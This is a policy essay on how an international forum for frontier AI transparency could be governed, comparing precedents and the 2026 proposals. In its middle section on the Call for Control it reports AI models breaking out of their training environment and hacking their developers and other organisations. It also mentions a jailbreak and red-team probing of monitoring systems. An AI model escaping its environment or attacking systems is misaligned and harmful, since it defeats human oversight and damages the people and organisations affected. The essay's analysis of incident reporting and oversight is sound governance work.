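# Open-governance models for an international forum on AI transparency

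## What a transparency forum would do, and what its designers must decide

A transparency forum for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a standing body that mainly collects, checks and shares information about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Its members could include AI companies, governments, independent researchers and civil society groups. It would not need the power to license or ban models. In 2026, AI companies and governments proposed an international body of roughly this kind but gave little detail about who would belong, who would make decisions and who would see which information.

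Other fields have already had to answer those questions. Engineers have written the internet's technical standards since the 1980s in meetings that anyone can join. Software companies have customs for sharing news of a security flaw before attackers learn of it. Oil and mining companies publish what they pay governments, and the governments publish what they receive. The rules of these bodies and many of their failures are public.

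### Why outsiders know so little

A frontier developer trains its model in private, tests it largely with its own staff, and often uses it internally before anyone else can. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but keep much of this information private. The leading companies also run internal systems more capable than the ones they sell. Some of this secrecy has legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure, but some of it hides practices such as training on unlicensed data. Either way, policymakers face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma": rules made early, on thin evidence, may be useless or harmful, but harm may occur while policymakers wait for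 proof.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. Thirteen companies averaged just under 41, compared with 58 for the companies in the previous year's edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition used rewritten criteria and scored several companies for the first time. Meta's 29-point drop and OpenAI's 14-point drop therefore partly reflect the new criteria. Some companies also stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before, which is better evidence of decline.

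The detailed results are more useful than the average score. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens to a model after release. They published many test results, but often described their methods in too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A developer can also release a model for anyone to download and still disclose little about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba had all released such models, and they averaged 30.

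Outside evaluators fill only part of the gap. Most of their assessments still rest on public information and public products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Evaluators who get more access usually get it through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what is published. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. Yet both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside them would leak secrets to rivals. That fear is reasonable, and it creates a problem for any forum because the information a company guards most closely can be what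 an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

Governments see more of frontier AI than the public does, but some see more than others. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, and Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described British fears that only Washington would review frontier AI. Governments also withhold information from the public. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right were asking the White House to publish its voluntary AI security framework. CAISSI, the US government's AI safety centre, is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff now also report informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A forum that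 got its information only from governments would be subject to their uneven access, their secrecy and informal reporting lines like CAISSI's.

Sharing documents alone would not let every member check a developer's claims. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven things that developers have and their opponents in legal disputes lack: the model, the data, internal documentation, logs of what the system did after release, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. A forum can pass on documents and logs fairly easily, but a member that cannot afford the computing power to rerun a test will still have to take the result on trust.

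### Six kinds of information

"Transparency" covers facts that are dangerous in different ways. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) begins to separate them for models that developers use in their own research and engineering. Much of its reasoning also applies to a forum, which would have to handle at least six kinds of facts.

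Before release, the developer may be the only one who knows what a model can do. If it keeps quiet about a jump in hacking ability, the people who defend banks and power grids get no warning. But if it publishes everything, rivals may learn about a new training run long before the product appears and speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive details to auditors and regulators first and publishing them after a short delay.

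Test results are the evidence behind claims about capability and safety. Developers hold most of them, and evaluators and government institutes hold some. Without them nobody can check a claim that a model is safe. But publishing results in full can spoil the test, because the questions may end up in the next model's training data. A detailed account of how a model helped with a weapons task could also help someone trying to build a weapon.

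How much a company can safely disclose about its safety measures depends on the measure. Charnock and colleagues separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch violations by hostile users or by the model itself. A company can describe its alignment practices without revealing much sensitive information, but a description of a particular monitoring system tells an attacker what to get around. Complete secrecy also has risks, because outsiders find holes that staff miss. David Rein of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. He needed deep access to do it, but the public did not need the same access.

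An incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or came close to it. Developers know about the incidents on their own premises, but customers, hospitals and police forces come across others, and no one has the full list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the lack of incident reporting as one reason it is hard to tell whether current safety practices work. While incidents stay secret, other companies can repeat the same mistakes. But publication brings lawsuits and bad press, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a company that expects to publish whatever it finds may stop looking very hard. California's SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but these reports do not automatically reach developers and governments in other countries.

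Security flaws are weaknesses that someone could exploit, for instance to steal a model or switch off its safeguards. The person who finds a flaw is often an outside researcher. Publishing it before it is fixed helps attackers, but never publishing it leaves other companies exposed to the same weakness and reduces the pressure on the developer to fix it. The usual compromise in software is an embargo, an agreed period in which only a few parties know about the flaw so that they can fix it before publication.

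Development plans cover what a company means to build, when, with how much computing power, and how much of its research it will hand over to AI. A few executives know these plans, and governments that learn of them only when the model is finished have lost their time to prepare. But rivals want this information more than any other, and competitors who swap plans may break competition law. A government that saw a company shift computing power towards internal research would learn that AI research was speeding up, but a rival that saw the same figure could speed up its own work in response.

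The harm from disclosing information often depends on who reads it, so a forum needs more options than publishing or withholding. Charnock and colleagues propose a high-level summary for the public and a detailed confidential report for regulators and trusted third parties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act similarly provide for confidential quarterly reports on risks from internal use. A forum with many kinds of members would probably need more than two access levels, each defining who may see a class of information and what they may do with it.

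None of this ensures that a report is true. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check. They think the temptation is weak, because regulators can later use the record that published statements leave. That seems optimistic for internal systems, where a false statement may never come to light. Their better example is a METR review for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models. A forum would need this kind of validation, in which someone other than the report's author checks that it is true and complete.

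### How a forum differs from other bodies

If an intruder used a frontier model to break into a hospital's network, a regulator could fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model. A standards body could rewrite the test that the model had passed. A scientific panel might assess the incident in a report a year or two later, and an inspectorate could examine the developer's logs on site. A transparency forum would have the more modest job of taking in a report of the incident, validating it, and getting it to the other developers and health ministries that need it while it is still useful.

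*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of possible international bodies, lists eight functions: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, spreading access to it, setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. It groups these functions into four model institutions.

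| Model institution | Main work | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Thin science; political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization, International Atomic Energy Agency, Financial Action Task Force | Getting states to join; keeping up with the technology |
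| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy frontier AI and spread access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Spreading dangerous uses along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Run large-scale technical safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from developers |

The eight functions do not include sharing information about particular companies' models. The closest is monitoring, which Ho and colleagues rank by how intrusive it is. The mildest form is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. Reviews of whether countries have adopted good rules, like those the Financial Action Task Force conducts for money laundering, are more intrusive, and nuclear-style inspections are more intrusive still. They warn that more intrusive monitoring is harder to get agreement on. A forum would start near the mild end, which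 would make it easier to set up but also easier to mislead. It could also give the other institutions information they need, such as facts that companies have not published for a scientific commission, and reports of which tests failed for the standards organisation that wrote them.

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) drew on a workshop with specialists on several of the same precedents. Its main lesson was to focus more on which functions AI needs than on which institution to copy. Microsoft sells AI and so has an interest in the answer, but the advice is sound. It also applies to a more recent proposal. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes a call by the head of Google DeepMind for a US-led body similar to the self-regulator of American brokerage firms. That body would test models, which it could do well while sharing very little with the rest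 of the world.

### "Open" and "multi-stakeholder"

Open governance means running a body by published rules that let outsiders join, see the work and influence decisions. Membership, proceedings and results can each be open separately. Open membership means that anyone who meets published conditions can join. Open proceedings means that non-members can watch the meetings or read the records. Open results means that anyone can read and use the results for free.

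A body can open its membership, its meetings or its publications without opening all three. A trade association may admit any company in its industry but meet behind closed doors. A court sits in public, but nobody can become a judge just by volunteering. A scientific panel may hand-pick its authors and deliberate in private, then release its report for free. The distinction matters for AI because a forum cannot discuss an unfixed security flaw in public. It could still admit members on published terms and publish an account of the discussion once the flaw is fixed.

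"Multi-stakeholder" is a vaguer word. It generally means giving companies, civil society and technical experts a formal role beside governments, or in place of them. Raymond and DeNardis (2015) define it more strictly in *Multistakeholderism* as two or more classes of actors governing something they regard as a public matter, under procedural rules that spread authority among them. They count four classes (states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society), which allows eleven possible combinations, even before considering how power is divided. They also found that internet governance often falls short of its multi-stakeholder rhetoric. *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* similarly argues that the label is too crude and that some of the processes using it are not particularly open or participatory.

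Even the history of the term "multistakeholder" is disputed. Milton Mueller, in a keynote published by the Internet Governance Project (2024), argued that the founders of the early internet bodies never used it. Standards writers at the Internet Engineering Task Force represented only themselves, and the founders of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, talked about "privatization". On his account, the internet community adopted "multistakeholder" between 2002 and 2005, when governments at a United Nations summit challenged ICANN's right to make policy. He argued that the friendly term obscured a radical arrangement in which private bodies made the decisions and governments only advised them. Alexander Klimburg replied in *The Internet's Two Bodies* (CircleID) that the US government papers behind ICANN spoke repeatedly of "stakeholders", and that discussion can make a decision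 legitimate even where nobody has a clear vote.

Mueller's point about the word still holds, because using "stakeholder" in a policy paper does not amount to having a model of government. Klimburg does show that the idea of including people other than engineers arose early. For a forum's designers, the useful part of the dispute is Mueller's question of who decides, and how, because a body can invite everyone to take part without sharing power with them.

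Mueller also thinks calls for global governance of AI are laughable. Everyone had a reason to cooperate on the domain name system because they all needed the same list of names, and he sees nothing comparable in AI. This is a strong objection to a world regulator. It is weaker against a forum that only shares information, but companies would still need a reason to report.

### Six choices

Labels are a poor guide to how such bodies work. The Transnational Institute's *Multi-stakeholderism*, a critical account, points out that the bodies overseeing sustainable fishing, timber and the diamond trade differ in their mix of members, decision rules and degree of success. It makes more sense to compare them by their individual design choices, six of which matter most for a transparency forum.

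1. Mandate: what the body is for, and what it may not touch. A narrow mandate is easier to agree on. A vague one invites members to fight over it later.
2. Membership: who may join, and who speaks for them. Many bodies sort members into constituencies, groups such as companies or civil society that choose their own representatives. Whoever draws the boundaries of the groups has already settled part of the outcome.
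3. Decision rule: unanimity, a majority vote, or rough consensus, under which members must address every objection but need not satisfy every objector. Unanimity gives each company and each government a veto over bad news.
4. Access to information: who sees what, when, and what they may do with it. This includes who can overrule a company that marks something confidential.
5. Funding and legal home: who pays, and which country's courts and government have power over the body. Both are routes to capture, in which one interest controls the decisions of a body that exists to balance or oversee it. Developers have the most money to offer, and the countries that host them have the most leverage.
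6. Breach and exit: what happens when a member breaks the rules or leaves. Dissatisfied members of an open-source software project can copy the code and continue under different management, which programmers call a fork. Members of a transparency forum have no such option with reports they were never allowed to see. Expulsion is an odd punishment here too, since a company with something to hide may be glad to go, and the forum would lose the information it most needs.

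## Proposals for an international frontier AI body

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security and a reported jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards). Anthropic switched both models off worldwide to comply, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Foreign governments had just seen the US government cut off a product their companies and agencies could use, which helps to explain the offer AI companies made them five days later.

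### Altman's forum and the offer of access

On 17 June the leaders of the G7 had lunch with about a dozen technology executives at Évian-les-Bains in France. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an international forum that would set accepted standards for testing, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks" and give countries a place to cooperate. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that the attendees had coalesced around a forum for "the different democratic countries". He hoped its standards would be a route to continued access to frontier models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind asked for a US-led coalition that would shape international rules. Nobody made a binding commitment.

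Altman made the offer of access explicit in the *Financial Times* on 1 July, saying the forum would make the technology available "to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Its members would include government representatives and independent technical experts, and it would serve as "a governance mechanism over the labs" to restrain unsafe racing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes a body that would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and would use access to models and markets to make countries and companies comply.

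Access to frontier models is a real reward for a country with no frontier developer. It gives developers much less reason to report their problems, because a company like OpenAI does not need a forum's permission to use its own models. The threat of losing markets might sway a developer, but only if member governments agree to keep uncertified models out. The forum also could not guarantee access while the US Commerce Department can cut it off by order.

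Altman cited aviation safety rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as precedents. The nuclear agency, founded in 1957, policed civilian nuclear energy while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals, so rivals can share an inspectorate. SiliconANGLE objects that inspectors can walk round an enrichment plant, but outsiders can barely see into the data centres where developers train frontier models. This is a serious problem for a body that certifies compliance. A forum that mainly passed on reports could start without solving it, but would have to take many of the reports on trust.

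Altman's rivals started from American institutions. Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that would have the power from its first day to block a release, and Hassabis wants the brokerage-style self-regulator described earlier. According to Axios, all three want the United States to set the terms. Two weeks after Altman's article, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard and the groundwork for a US-led global framework. Under that plan, other countries would join a system whose main rules Americans had already written.

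Critics cited by Axios fear regulatory capture, since the largest developers already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complex certification process and start-ups do not. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends taking the companies' offer on condition that government and civil society join the standards process and the results are enforceable. Those conditions would help, but the reward creates another route to capture, because a government that depends on a company's goodwill for its supply of models may hesitate to ask it awkward questions.

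### The Financial Stability Board

At the Évian lunch, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, likened the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to an OpenAI official cited by Semafor. Carney chaired that board from 2011 to 2018. The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, created it in 2009 after the financial crisis to look for risks that cross borders and coordinate the national authorities that deal with them.

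The Financial Stability Board's members are finance ministries, central banks, financial regulators and international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. Commercial banks are not members. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, borrowed from the board's design when it proposed an international AI body. According to the notes to SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, the number of representatives a country sends to the plenary, the board's main decision-making body, depends on the size of its economy, its financial markets and its arrangements for financial stability. The plenary works by consensus, so countries with more representatives cannot outvote the others.

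The board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Members agree to apply international financial standards at home and to let other members review how well they have done so, and the board publishes the reviews. A government that falls behind risks embarrassment and perhaps warier investors. Binding enforcement happens within each country, where a supervisor can inspect a bank's books and fine it for breaking the rules.

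The Financial Stability Board coordinates regulators who could already demand information from banks. Few governments have comparable powers over a frontier AI developer, and most of the leading developers are in the United States or China. An AI version of the board would at first have few regulators to coordinate and would depend on information that companies and their home governments chose to share. Carney's comparison also fits badly with the forum Lehane described. The Financial Stability Board includes China's finance ministry and central bank but not the industry it monitors, whereas Lehane's forum was for democracies and the companies were helping to design it.

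### The Call for Control and the Security Council

Incidents involving AI agents over the summer gave governments a more concrete reason to act. In July a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three other organisations, as the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* recounts. On 21 September a group of leaders headed by those of Norway and Finland responded with a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026).

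The Call asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. It also asks United Nations member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Such an institution would do far more than a transparency forum, but the leaders asked states only to explore it.

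On 21 September, the signatories were leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The list had grown to 21 countries a day later, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and to 22 by late October. It was unusually broad, with Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates alongside Germany and Canada. But as of 22 September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Apart from the European Commission, which has legal powers over general-purpose models sold in the European Union, the signatories had little means of compelling the largest developers to do anything.

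The UN Security Council discussed the subject on 23 September, at a high-level meeting where a scientist and three chief executives spoke. According to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), an account by China's state news agency, Xinhua, all four wanted better reporting of incidents but proposed different systems. Yoshua Bengio, the scientist, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted fast reporting and classification, with secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about vulnerabilities. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents significant to global security, which would presumably leave out most near misses.

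Clément Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, was a victim, suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step logs of what an AI agent did. Other companies could use these logs to check whether the same agent had been in their own systems, but attackers could also learn of a route that might still be open. Altman's closed channels avoid that danger but leave out most of the people who might have been hit. The speakers did not resolve this question, which is again about access levels.

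### Wong's pilot and the aviation model

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made the most practical of the autumn's proposals on 28 October, at an online meeting of the Call's supporters. He said that the world learns about the safety of frontier models from their developers, yet businesses and governments run into serious failures and near misses when they use the models. Many of those cases may not trigger any existing duty to report. He suggested that interested countries and other parties agree on common incident categories and on what information to share. They would then exchange reports securely, find out what works, and only later consider a wider framework, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

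Wong's model was international aviation, where investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes. Aviation gets many near-miss reports because it protects the people who send them. In the United States, a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA, which licenses and punishes pilots, pays for the system, but NASA runs it, so the report goes to people with no power over the pilot. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. They return the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name, and the pilot keeps it as proof of filing.

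FAA rules also forbid the agency to use the report against its sender, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But pilots have a reason to report, because the agency waives the fine or suspension if they reported within ten days, did not act deliberately, caused no accident, committed no crime and have no violation on record from the previous five years.

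Parts of this would carry over to AI. A forum could receive reports without having any power to punish, and governments could promise not to penalise a company based on its own report. Anonymity is much harder because the world has only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots in the United States alone. If a report describes a group of agents that escaped from training and attacked a model-sharing platform, everyone will know which company it came from, even if the company isn't named. Anonymity would work better for the users Wong had in mind, or for individual engineers.

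The FAA excludes accidents from the confidential system, which covers lesser events that nobody would otherwise hear about. Separate investigators with powers to collect evidence handle accidents. Wong's pilot would take reports of both serious failures and near misses through the same channel. A company might then hope for lenient treatment after causing harm, or might withhold near misses for fear of an investigation. The participants would need to decide which reports to protect before asking for any.

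### The Paris Declaration

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video. The meeting produced a joint declaration on AI safety and security, the closest that governments and companies have come to agreeing on what a forum would do. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains firm promises, qualified promises and some passages that are worded like promises but contain no commitment.

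The parties to the declaration agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared repository that anyone can read. The repository "could" include protocols for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), testing tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. This would be a solid start for a transparency forum because outsiders lack comparable results. But the declaration names no host, budget or deadline. It also assigns no one to decide what counts as non-sensitive, so each company will presumably decide for itself.

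Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, with no stated exceptions. Their commitment to support independent evaluation is much more hedged. It applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already gives evaluators limited access could comply without expanding that access. Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments' clearest promise is to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, which is also the closest the declaration comes to aviation's protection of individuals who report problems.

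The wording on incidents is the weakest. The heading commits everyone to information sharing and early warning, but the signatories only call rapid alert systems "essential" and do not undertake to build one. They "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious ones, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Macron announced afterwards that everyone had made commitments on better sharing of alerts, which overstates the text. The exchanges it describes would take place among companies and governments. Hospitals, independent researchers and the public would have to wait for whatever information reached the repository.

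It is unclear who signed the Paris declaration, because its Canadian and Dutch versions differ. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups: Bengio's research organisation LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri. The Dutch version of 10 November adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, bringing the number of states to nine. It omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which leaves nine companies, and lists no civil-society or research groups. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was open to new endorsements and still changing, so the four groups may have been left out through careless copying or because they count as supporters and not signatories.

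The text also differs between versions. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas where results are urgent. The Dutch version and the host's own page, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification". A standing body with a secretariat would at least keep one official text and one list of members.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the declaration. The United States did not, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google and Meta are two of the four companies that gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Germany and Singapore, which both supported the September Call, are not on either list. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety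 group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. For a transparency forum, it is at least as serious that the declaration provides no new recipient for companies' incident reports.

### Britain's G20 plan

Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it for a global AI agreement. In September he presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. A day later, Stan (2026) noted an obvious difficulty in *'Rise to this moment'*, which is that President Trump rejects global AI rules.

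The plan was named the "Manchester Compact" on 30 November and gained four proposed guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute was to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where the presidency changes hands.

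The guardrails on openness and independent checks come close to a mandate for a transparency forum. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". Liam Byrne, the member of parliament questioning him, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about its use of AI in safety work. He asked whether the companies would accept such principles. Burnham answered that people in the labs were asking for intervention. That may well be true, but a company can want rules in general and still redact evidence about its own work.

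The British plan does not yet include an institution. By early December Burnham was working on a "coalition of the willing", according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. He had very little time to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. A coalition would let him go ahead without Washington's consent, but he would lose the main advantage of working through the G20, which is that the United States and China are both members.

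### The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience

The most detailed design is in SCSP's paper on the Forum on AI Risk and Resilience, which is older than the other proposals. The paper is undated, but its notes cite sources from 2023. It proposes a body under the G20 with three concerns: criminals and terrorists who misuse generative AI, serious harm to society such as discrimination, and uses of AI that interfere with other states' sovereignty. Members would agree on standards without a treaty, and national regulators could then apply them independently.

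The paper proposes that membership start with the G20 and extend to any other state, such as the United Arab Emirates, that is home to an AI developer above a set threshold of computing power. Companies above the threshold would become full voting members. Academics and civil society would not vote, but would have one or more advisory committees to balance the companies.

States together hold two thirds of the voting power, and companies hold one third. Within the states' share, each government has one vote for every qualifying company it hosts, with a minimum of one. Suppose that 19 countries join and ten companies qualify, six of them American, three Chinese and one French, and that companies have equal votes. The United States would have six of the governments' 26 votes, China three, and France and the 16 other countries one each. The American government would therefore hold 6/26 of two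 thirds, or about 15 per cent of the total, and the six American companies another 20 per cent. China and its companies would together hold about 18 per cent, and the 16 countries with no qualifying company would share about 41 per cent.

The weighting formally keeps governments dominant over companies, as SCSP intends, but in the example the American government and the ten companies would together have 49 per cent of the votes. The Chinese companies would probably not vote with the American government, but the margin is still thin for a system meant to put public interests first. The formula also gives members a strong reason to fight over where the threshold is set, because a country gains votes when a second domestic company passes it and loses one when two of them merge.

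SCSP's proposal gives more attention to funding. It argues that suspicion of capture would ruin the forum if people saw the companies as paying for it. States would therefore provide most of the budget, in proportion to their votes, and companies would provide a smaller share, split according to their market value. Enforcement would work much as it does at the Financial Stability Board. Members would review one another's regulators, and investors would be less willing to put money into countries with bad reviews. SCSP cites the effect on foreign investment in Pakistan when the Financial Action Task Force put the country on its money-laundering grey list.

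The table sets this design beside the main 2026 texts, using the six choices from the previous section.

| Choice | Altman's forum | Call for Control | Wong's pilot | Paris Declaration | SCSP's forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Standards, risk analysis, access to models | Standards, verification, meetings at capability thresholds | Exchange of incident and near-miss reports | Shared evaluations; perhaps incident alerts | Compatible national rules |
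| Membership | Governments, experts, "others" | UN member states | Interested countries and other parties | States and companies; place of civil society unclear | G20, other host states, large developers |
| Decision rule | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Weighted votes, two thirds to states |
| Access to information | Not stated | Evaluators get "sufficient access" | Secure exchange among participants | Public sees "non-sensitive" findings | Not stated |
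| Funding and legal home | US-led; funding not stated | Builds on existing mechanisms; funding not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Under the G20; states pay most |
| Breach and exit | Loss of access to models | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Peer review and market pressure; exit not stated |

None of the proposals settles both who makes decisions and who can see which information. SCSP sets out detailed voting rules, but its forum would write standards and has no rules for handling confidential information. Wong and the Paris signatories address access to information first and leave decision-making for later. That order is sensible for a pilot among friendly participants, but it becomes risky once they receive the first embarrassing report and disagree about whether to publish it.

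### Whether China should belong

Amodei argued at Évian for a coalition of allies. According to The Next Web, he wanted cooperation on structured access to frontier models, on trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and on the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. Governments can share information with allies that they would never share with a rival, and access to models and chips is a more valuable reward if outsiders cannot get it. OpenAI's version puts more weight on values. Lehane writes of a "democratic vision for AI", and his forum was for democratic countries. Trump sees AI as a race, and wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Someone who believes that has little reason to share information with a rival.

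The coalition's weak point is allied support. France and the EU have their own approach to regulation and have not agreed to follow an American one. The June export controls also showed them that Washington could act against a leading American developer and cut off its foreign customers without waiting for any coalition.

SCSP argues that including China serves American interests. Standards work better when they cover most of the world economy, and even if Chinese membership led to deadlock, it would discourage China from gathering other countries into a rival body whose rules the United States would dislike ("forum shopping"). This worry has become more concrete since then. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* concludes that China wants to build alternative institutions for AI governance. But a government with a seat in one body can still found another,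 so the argument for accepting deadlock seems optimistic.

The better argument for including China is that a forum of allies would have no Chinese member to report an incident involving a Chinese model, even if the agent broke into a hospital in a member country. The German Marshall Fund's article listed Kimi-K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, among the models that had acted outside the limits of their safety tests, along with American ones. The article, written in the week of Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington, predicted that the talks would achieve little but urged both sides to start building channels before they needed them.

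At the Security Council, Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that would let states verify one another's commitments. These proposals conflict with his coalition only if a single body has to handle both. There is a strong case for excluding rivals from information they could exploit directly, such as unfixed security flaws and development plans, but a weak case for excluding them from a short warning that a certain kind of agent has started breaking out of its tests.

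In a step in this direction, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents after the September summit, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A channel between two governments could carry an urgent warning faster than a forum with dozens of members. But Kenya, which signed the Call for Control, would learn of an incident only if one of the two governments chose to share it.

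## The Frontier Model Forum and the Hiroshima reporting framework

Organisations already share information about frontier AI through two channels, both opened in early 2025. Six American companies privately exchange information about security flaws and warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A larger and more varied group of organisations answers a public questionnaire about how they manage risk. The G7 commissioned the questionnaire, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs it. Both channels are voluntary and were set up without a treaty.

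### A club of six companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. It is a 501(c)(6) non-profit, a US tax category that includes trade associations, although the Forum says it does not lobby. Its members fund it through fees. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025, a very small fraction of what its members spend on AI. The Forum also manages what is left of a $12 million fund for outside safety research, to which the four founders and several philanthropists contributed.

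The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must have a record on safety, which means publicly acknowledging the risks, publishing guidelines for dealing with them, supporting outside research and having a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

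The Forum defines a frontier model more loosely than the term suggests. A model qualifies if it beats every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company can join even if its models are somewhat behind the best. None of the published conditions excludes Chinese developers. But three of the six members have used the Forum to detect Chinese companies copying their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), so the Forum seems unlikely to admit one.

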